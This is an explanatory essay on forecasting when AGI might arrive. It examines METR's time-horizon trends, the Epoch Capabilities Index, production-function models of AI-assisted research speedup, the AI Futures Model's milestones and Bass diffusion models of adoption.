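The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and measured many of the models again. The estimated rate depends on both the period and the tasks:

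| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| Original 170 | 2023–2025 | 165 days |
| Enlarged set of 228 | 2023–2025 | 131 days |
| Enlarged set of 228 | 2024–2025 | 89 days |

Forecasters now often quote the 131-day figure as a doubling time of about four months. Part of the change from seven months is real acceleration, since growth after 2023 was faster even on the original tasks. The rest comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

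By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks even in the enlarged set. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might have moved that estimate to 8 or 20 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55). Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

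Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and experienced programmers would have to take weeks away from their jobs. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates too.

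Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the variation between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If a forecaster's horizons are all 2.3 times too long, the forecast date is too early by only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time itself wrong.

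### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, and that a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The number of doublings is

*n = log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) = 6.97*

Seven doublings at 4.3 months each take 30 months and end in about September 2028. At seven months each, they take 49 months and end in spring 2030. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same 2,000-hour mark and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace products.

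The November 2026 measurement is a rough early check on the two trends. By then the faster trend implied a horizon of 58 hours and the slower one 35. The measured horizon was a working week, or 40 hours, which is closer to the slower trend, but the starting figure was only a lower limit and METR has since changed the tasks. Restarting both trends from the November measurement hardly changes the dates. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubled every seven.

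These calculations assume that every doubling takes equally long. If the first took 4.3 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 22 months instead of 30. Infinitely many more would fit into the following 21 months, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. This may be less absurd than it sounds, because someone who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, and an AI system with the same skills might have no particular limit either.

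Some evidence suggests that doublings are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. It can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the best models already had horizons longer than 30 minutes by the end of 2024.

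### No agreed horizon for AGI

The choices of a working year and a 50% success rate are both arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, and that AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A project that takes an experienced employee a year might therefore count as ten years' work on METR's scale. The next table shows how much these choices matter, starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and using the logistic curve for the higher success rates.

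| Requirement | Doublings | Year at 4.3 months each | Year at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's task (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | 2027 | 2028 |
| A year's task, 50% | 7.0 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A year's task, 80% | 9.3 | 2029 | 2031 |
| A year's task for an experienced employee (ten times longer for a newcomer), 50% | 10.3 | 2029 | 2032 |
| A year's task, 99% | 14.7 | 2031 | 2034 |

All these dates are for software and related work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A domain whose horizon is a thousand times shorter would need ten more doublings to catch up, or three and a half to six years at these rates.

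The growth rate can also differ between domains. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had workers judge AI's answers, and the workers already accepted most of them on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024, when METR put GPT-4o's horizon in software at under ten minutes. But the success rate rose by only about ten percentage points over the next five quarters. The workers may have accepted looser work than METR's automatic scoring would have, but a forecaster who used these data would still start with a much longer horizon than METR's and expect much slower growth.

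Long tasks are also only part of what jobs require. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A receptionist may never do anything that takes a week, but needs to deal with people and remember what happened yesterday. An AI system could have a one-year time horizon on software tasks and still be unable to do that job. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody has a way to convert that definition into a number of hours on METR's tests.

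### The Epoch Capabilities Index and signs of acceleration

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one broader scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Combining them is hard because benchmarks differ in difficulty and stop being useful at different times. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from history to law. The best score rose from 44% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, and then could hardly rise further because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

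The index uses item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In a common version, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results place the two tests on the same scale, which then covers models that took only one of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the cost of combining so many benchmarks is that the index is harder to interpret. A horizon of ten hours means something to anyone who has had a job, whereas 150 points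 means only that a model is better than one with 130.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used the ECI and three other measures to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once. The remaining five curved upwards at different rates, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

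With eight curves to choose from, one will usually fit past data well by chance, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its average error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. It also checked whether leaving out any single observation would change which curve predicted best.

| Measure | Earliest starting point for predictions | Evidence of acceleration |
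|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems | January 2025 | None |

The pair of lines did best across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the rising curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is good evidence that progress accelerated after 2023 but cannot establish how fast it is now. Curves that nearly agree over the next six months can differ by years on when a distant threshold such as AGI will be reached.

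WeirdML may be the exception because it allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have detected only a large change.

### Tests that are easy to check

The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers also use these checks in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress should therefore be fastest where answers are easy to check. Benchmark designers prefer problems of this kind too, so a trend in benchmark scores may overstate progress towards general ability. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

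Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If that held for all work, messiness would delay AGI by a fixed number of doublings without changing the slope of the trend. But a program scored every task, so the comparison excluded work whose quality only a person can judge.

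METR tested models on some work of that kind for its November update. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged that none of the designs were useful to them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some improvement on the design task, where METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier but now rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline. METR ran few tasks like this, so nobody can yet draw a reliable trend from the results. Such tests still matter a great deal to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research, a possibility that METR has also studied more directly at Anthropic.

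The models with the best index scores also fall short in ordinary office work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. Faisal reports that the horizon on this work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and nine at Google. Naam used the same models' ECI scores to estimate their horizons on METR's tests, which came out 33 and 41 times as long. A gap of that size is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, the horizon on real work would trail METR's trend by roughly two to three years.

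Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If so, the slope of METR's line is also wrong, and extending it will give dates that are increasingly too early. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for this. The comparison also relies on estimated horizons, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Employees could be giving harder problems to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, the size of the gap is hard to dismiss because METR and Epoch AI have found similar weaknesses in their own tests.

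### Why a straight line may beat a detailed model

A straight line through past results may predict better than a detailed model because it leaves out almost everything known about how AI improves. A detailed model has to estimate spending, chips, algorithms and the compute that AGI needs. An error in any of these changes the predicted date, as an error in the rate of algorithmic progress did in Cotra's model. A line fitted to measured ability needs only a level and a slope, and its data already include the effect of better algorithms, even if nobody has measured that effect correctly.

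More complicated curves also leave more room for error. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off at some maximum, because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of that maximum. Nagy and colleagues similarly found that Nordhaus's law forecast badly even though it fitted past data well.

Extending the line is reliable only if the causes of past progress continue at the same combined rate. Epoch AI's results show that this rate can change within a short period. A forecaster extending a single line in early 2024 could not have learned from it that reasoning models were coming. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast, based on the long-run trend, of a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, it already looked too low. But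 an error of one doubling shifts the forecast by only four to seven months, far less than the differences between forecasters who build detailed models of AGI.

Over longer periods, a forecaster needs some reason to expect the causes of the trend to continue. Data centres already under construction provide one for the next year or two, and a weaker one until 2028, when the faster trend reaches a working year. The slower trend reaches it in 2030, by which time growth in compute may have slowed, as Whitfill and colleagues modelled. Ability would then improve more slowly than the trend predicts, and to know how much more slowly, a forecaster would need to estimate how strongly ability depends on compute.

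## When AI speeds up AI research

The trends in compute, algorithms and ability all come from years in which people did nearly all the research, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed that people would keep doing it. But developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so the models are helping to produce the progress that forecasters want to predict. Forecasters call the resulting speedup AI R&D acceleration.

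A straight line through past scores cannot account for AI speeding up AI research, because its slope reflects how fast people could do research in the past. As an invented example, suppose AGI is six years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace once, AGI takes three years. If the pace starts at double and rises continuously, doubling again with every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, AGI takes about 15 months. If the pace doubles but returns to normal after a year because the easy improvements are gone, AGI takes five years. All three futures could follow from the same past data, so choosing between them requires a theory of what AI research depends on.

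### Labour and experiments

Economists describe what a process needs with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple one for AI research in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

*rate of algorithmic progress = k × L^0.55 × X^0.45*

Here *L* is research labour, *X* is the compute available for experiments, and *k* is a constant. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because researchers then have more ideas than they can test.

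In Greenblatt's measure of labour, a fourfold gain means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less.

A fourfold gain in labour multiplies algorithmic progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Overall progress rises by less again, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Greenblatt assumes that algorithms supply two thirds of progress and training compute one third, so the overall rate becomes

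*(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75*

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and they lead to very different results:

| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress with 4× labour | Overall progress with 4× labour | Labour gain needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.1× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

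The labour needed to speed up progress also depends on how progress is split between algorithms and training compute. If algorithms supply 45% of progress, as the estimates from Genewein and colleagues imply, labour must increase 8.4-fold to double the overall rate, even with the middle exponent.

This formula lets researchers make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder, without any limit. In another standard formula, labour and experiments replace each other less easily:

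*rate = 1 ÷ (0.55/L + 0.45/X)*

With *X* fixed at 1, a fourfold gain in labour gives a rate of 1.7, and infinitely fast labour gives only 2.2. Without more experiments, overall progress could then never exceed about 1.8 times its old rate. Greenblatt thinks the first formula is more accurate for gains of less than thirtyfold, but nobody has tested either formula with gains that large.

Anthropic once expected labour to matter much less. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's model.

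### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

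The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result depends partly on internal models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

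When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The lower figure matters for forecasting when any company will reach AGI, because one company can improve twice as fast by catching up with its competitors even if the whole field does not.

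METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably contributed more in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The gain so far therefore comes from people working with AI, and a company can depart from its historical trend without an automated researcher.

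Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up its competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which the production function describes. Access to it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

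The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing the maximum. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. An acceleration confined to tasks with clear answers would bring AGI closer by less than the headline figure suggests.

### A later start with reasoning models

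In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposed a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that acceleration to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and on the sparse public data, it looks roughly linear before and after the change.

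This explanation fits METR's lower estimate for all developers. The field as a whole sped up with reasoning models in 2024, so most of the earlier period that METR used for comparison already includes the faster pace. The explanation would also mean that the acceleration is a one-off. It is consistent with METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025.

OpenAI's earlier acceleration shows that progress can double in speed without AI doing research, but Anthropic's similar acceleration may still have a different cause. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its evidence is redacted, so the weight given to that judgement depends on how much one trusts METR.

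### How much of the acceleration comes from chips

METR's exclusion of training compute does not exclude compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the omission matters a great deal. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute costs the same however much a company uses, the best response is to increase it *K*-fold as well. The rate of algorithmic progress then rises by

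*K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K*

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and experiment compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions reduces AI's share to 44% and leaves 36% for experiment compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20%.

The assumption of a constant cost is doubtful. Anthropic can get more experiment compute by buying or renting chips, or by taking them from training and paying customers, and each extra chip is likely to cost more than the last, as the rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests. If the cost of an additional unit rises as the power η of the amount used, the best response to a *K*-fold gain in labour is to multiply compute by only

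*K^(0.55 ÷ (0.55 + η))*

A company may also take time to move its chips, and the exponents themselves are uncertain. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | AI's share | Experiment compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's case | 44% | 36% |
| Cost of extra compute rises 15% with each doubling | 50% | 30% |
| Cost of extra compute rises 50% with each doubling | 57% | 23% |
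| Experiment compute rises by only the square root of *K* | 57% | 23% |
| Exponent on labour is 0.7 | 56% | 24% |
| Exponent on labour is 0.3 | 24% | 56% |
| No extra experiment compute | 80% | 0% |

Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half is fragile, because a fairly small rise in cost is enough to bring it back to half. The broader claim that hardware accounts for a substantial part is much more robust. AI would keep the full 80% only if Anthropic had responded to a large productivity gain without adding any experiment compute beyond its earlier trend. That seems unlikely, since the company was renting whole data centres from a competitor.

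METR and Tadepalli may also be attributing the acceleration differently. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI caused the purchase, and METR could reasonably attribute the whole effect to AI. That might satisfy someone asking whether AI caused the acceleration, but a forecaster who wants to know whether it will continue still needs to separate the effect of faster labour from the effect of extra compute. If AI sped up labour 2.5-fold and Anthropic increased experiment compute to match, overall progress would be twice as fast. Without the extra chips, it would be only 1.4 times as fast.

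Even if Tadepalli is right, a forecaster could not have predicted the acceleration from chip prices, because the extra experiments depended on a company choosing to spend more or to use its existing chips differently. Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that experiment compute rose along with AI's help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, and a series of such figures going back to 2024 would show whether that rise happened.

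### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gain in labour that would explain METR's result. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, and training compute has not grown faster than before, then algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, giving each an exponent of 0.5, so the gain in labour is the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times.

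Cotra thinks the present gain must be even higher, perhaps tenfold. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Because the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, AI has to supply more and more labour just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR warned in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and loosely framed questions, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Cotra's starting point of a full doubling due to AI is also higher than METR's central figures imply. If AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its own contribution is about 1.7-fold. Greenblatt's exponents then give much smaller gains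 in labour, especially if Anthropic added experiment compute at the same time:

| Overall acceleration due to AI | Labour gain, experiment compute on its old trend | Labour gain, experiment compute rising equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0× (Cotra's starting point) | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| 1.7× (80% of METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 3.8× | 2.1× |
| 1.3× (80% of METR's estimate with all developers) | 2.0× | 1.5× |

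These figures would all be higher if they included Cotra's allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Even so, METR's results are compatible with researchers working twice or ten times as fast.

More direct measurements have not narrowed the range much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa used the same figure to estimate a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone.

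A randomised experiment can measure how much AI helps researchers work faster without relying on their own estimates. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold gain. The gain over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. But this was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer could time, and it didn't test the harder job of deciding what to work on.

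### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much extra labour each improvement in AI supplies, compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find. Adding labour to the growth equation that Whitfill and colleagues used gives a growth rate for algorithms, *A*, of

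*a = k × L^0.55 × X^0.45 ÷ A^β*

A larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. Suppose that AI does so much of the work that labour depends on the quality of the algorithms, as *A^φ*. If experiment compute stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to

*A^(0.55φ − β)*

Progress keeps accelerating if 0.55φ is greater than β, and slows if it is less. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips. If β is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to multiply research labour by more than 3.5. If developers could increase experiment compute in step with labour, a doubling of labour would be enough.

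Nobody has a good estimate of φ, and one year of faster progress at a single company is not enough to produce one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But acceleration could continue for a year without being self-sustaining, particularly if rising experiment budgets are helping to drive it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has built feedback of this kind into a detailed model. It has three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and finally improves itself with little human help. Three milestones matter most for the dates:

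| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model links ability to effective compute, which combines physical compute with the gain from better algorithms. The forecasters choose the amount needed for an Automated Coder, and the model simulates how quickly developers reach it as AI does more of the research. The threshold is therefore as important as it was in Cotra's biological anchors, but the forecasters base it on recent AI systems instead of the brain.

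Its builders first used METR's time horizons to set the threshold. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

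The forecasters were uneasy about relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the threshold, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

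*log₂(19) × 5 = 21 months*

The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecasters derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it would arrive about six months earlier. After combining all their evidence in August, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

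METR's assessment appeared less than three months later and surprised all of them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected much less, an increase of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

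The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The members also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
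| Extend the gain in labour that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because the methods rely heavily on METR's assessment and on data from Anthropic. The last row needs particular caution because it comes from model runs that Lifland and colleagues had judged very unlikely. They ran the model with many combinations of assumptions and kept the runs that matched METR's figure. So large a prediction error may mean that the model's structure is wrong as well as its settings. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a smaller, 1.2-fold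 acceleration in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The target of 1.7 is also based on METR's figure of 80%. With Tadepalli's 44%, AI's own contribution would be about 1.4-fold, which would be much less surprising and would presumably select slower runs. The dispute over experiment compute therefore affects the forecast date.

### The case for slower progress

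Some forecasts that include AI-assisted research still give later dates. In February 2026, Kwa used a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the spring, put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. That was almost double the earlier estimate of 15%, but it still left later dates much more likely. Both forecasts came before METR's assessment, so they don't respond to that evidence, but they show how far it had to move people.

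The researcher Ege Erdil still expected a much later date after METR's assessment appeared. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (the rapid, self-sustaining improvement that follows if the feedback is strong enough) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

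In 2025, Erdil set out reasons to expect AGI to take a long time. AI research needs experiments as well as thought, so a company with millions of automated researchers could still lack the chips to run their experiments. Past gains in ability also came with enormous increases in compute, which developers cannot repeat many more times before they run short of money and electricity. If AGI needs several more advances on that scale, faster coding alone will not produce them.

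METR's findings count against a strong version of the argument about experiments. If a shortage of chips were already severely limiting research, AI could hardly have sped it up as much as METR thinks. But Tadepalli's analysis makes a weaker version more plausible, that the present pace depends on a supply of experiment compute that can't keep growing as fast as AI's ability to use it. Erdil's distribution is wide enough to include a very early date. The AI Futures Project and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is in the next two years, but both consider it more than a remote possibility.

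Patel's forecast moved in the opposite direction the same month. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

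Progress in mathematics is a reasonable guide to how quickly AI can learn to produce difficult ideas, but a worse guide to how quickly a laboratory can use them. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while testing whether a new training method works at full scale may take thousands of chips for weeks. A forecaster who expects AI research to follow mathematics therefore also assumes that developers will have enough compute to test their models' output.

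## Adoption forecasts and the argument that AGI depends on deployment

Some researchers think AI will learn many skills only through use in hospitals, in offices and on roads. If they are right, faster laboratory research may not bring AGI much closer, and the date of AGI depends partly on how fast people adopt AI. Forecasters have been predicting the adoption of new products for decades.

### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

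Use of a successful product tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people have the product, speeds up as buyers copy one another, and slows again when most people who want it have it. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass described this with an equation that forecasters still use. In the notation of *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, it is

*f(t) ÷ (1 − F(t)) = p + q × F(t)*

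*F(t)* is the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by time *t*, and *f(t)* is the rate at which that share is growing. The left side is therefore the rate of buying among eventual buyers who haven't bought yet. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, measures buying by people who don't wait for anyone else. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly past buyers attract new ones. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.42, the remaining buyers purchase at a rate of 2% a year at launch and 23% a year once half of all eventual buyers have the product.

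To predict actual sales, a forecaster also needs the ceiling, *M*, the number of people who will ever buy. If *Y* people have bought so far, a technical note from the software company DecisionPro gives the rate of sales as

*n = pM + (q − p)Y − (q/M)Y²*

Early sales provide very little information about the ceiling. A high ceiling with a low *p* can give the same first term as a low ceiling with a high *p*. The last term, which eventually stops the growth, is tiny while *Y* is small compared with *M*. The table shows two hypothetical products, one that will reach 20% of the population (*p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.42) and one that will reach 80% (*p* = 0.005, *q* = 0.405).

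| Years after launch | Users if the ceiling is 20% | Users if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 16% | 34% |
| 20 | 20% | 78% |

A survey with an error of one percentage point could not tell these products apart for five years. The difference becomes clear only when sales of the first product start to fall, after about seven years. Forecast Pro's *Bass Diffusion*, a page from a software manual, tells users with fewer than five data points to set *p*, *q* and the number of potential buyers themselves, so the forecast of the final level is the forecaster's own assumption.

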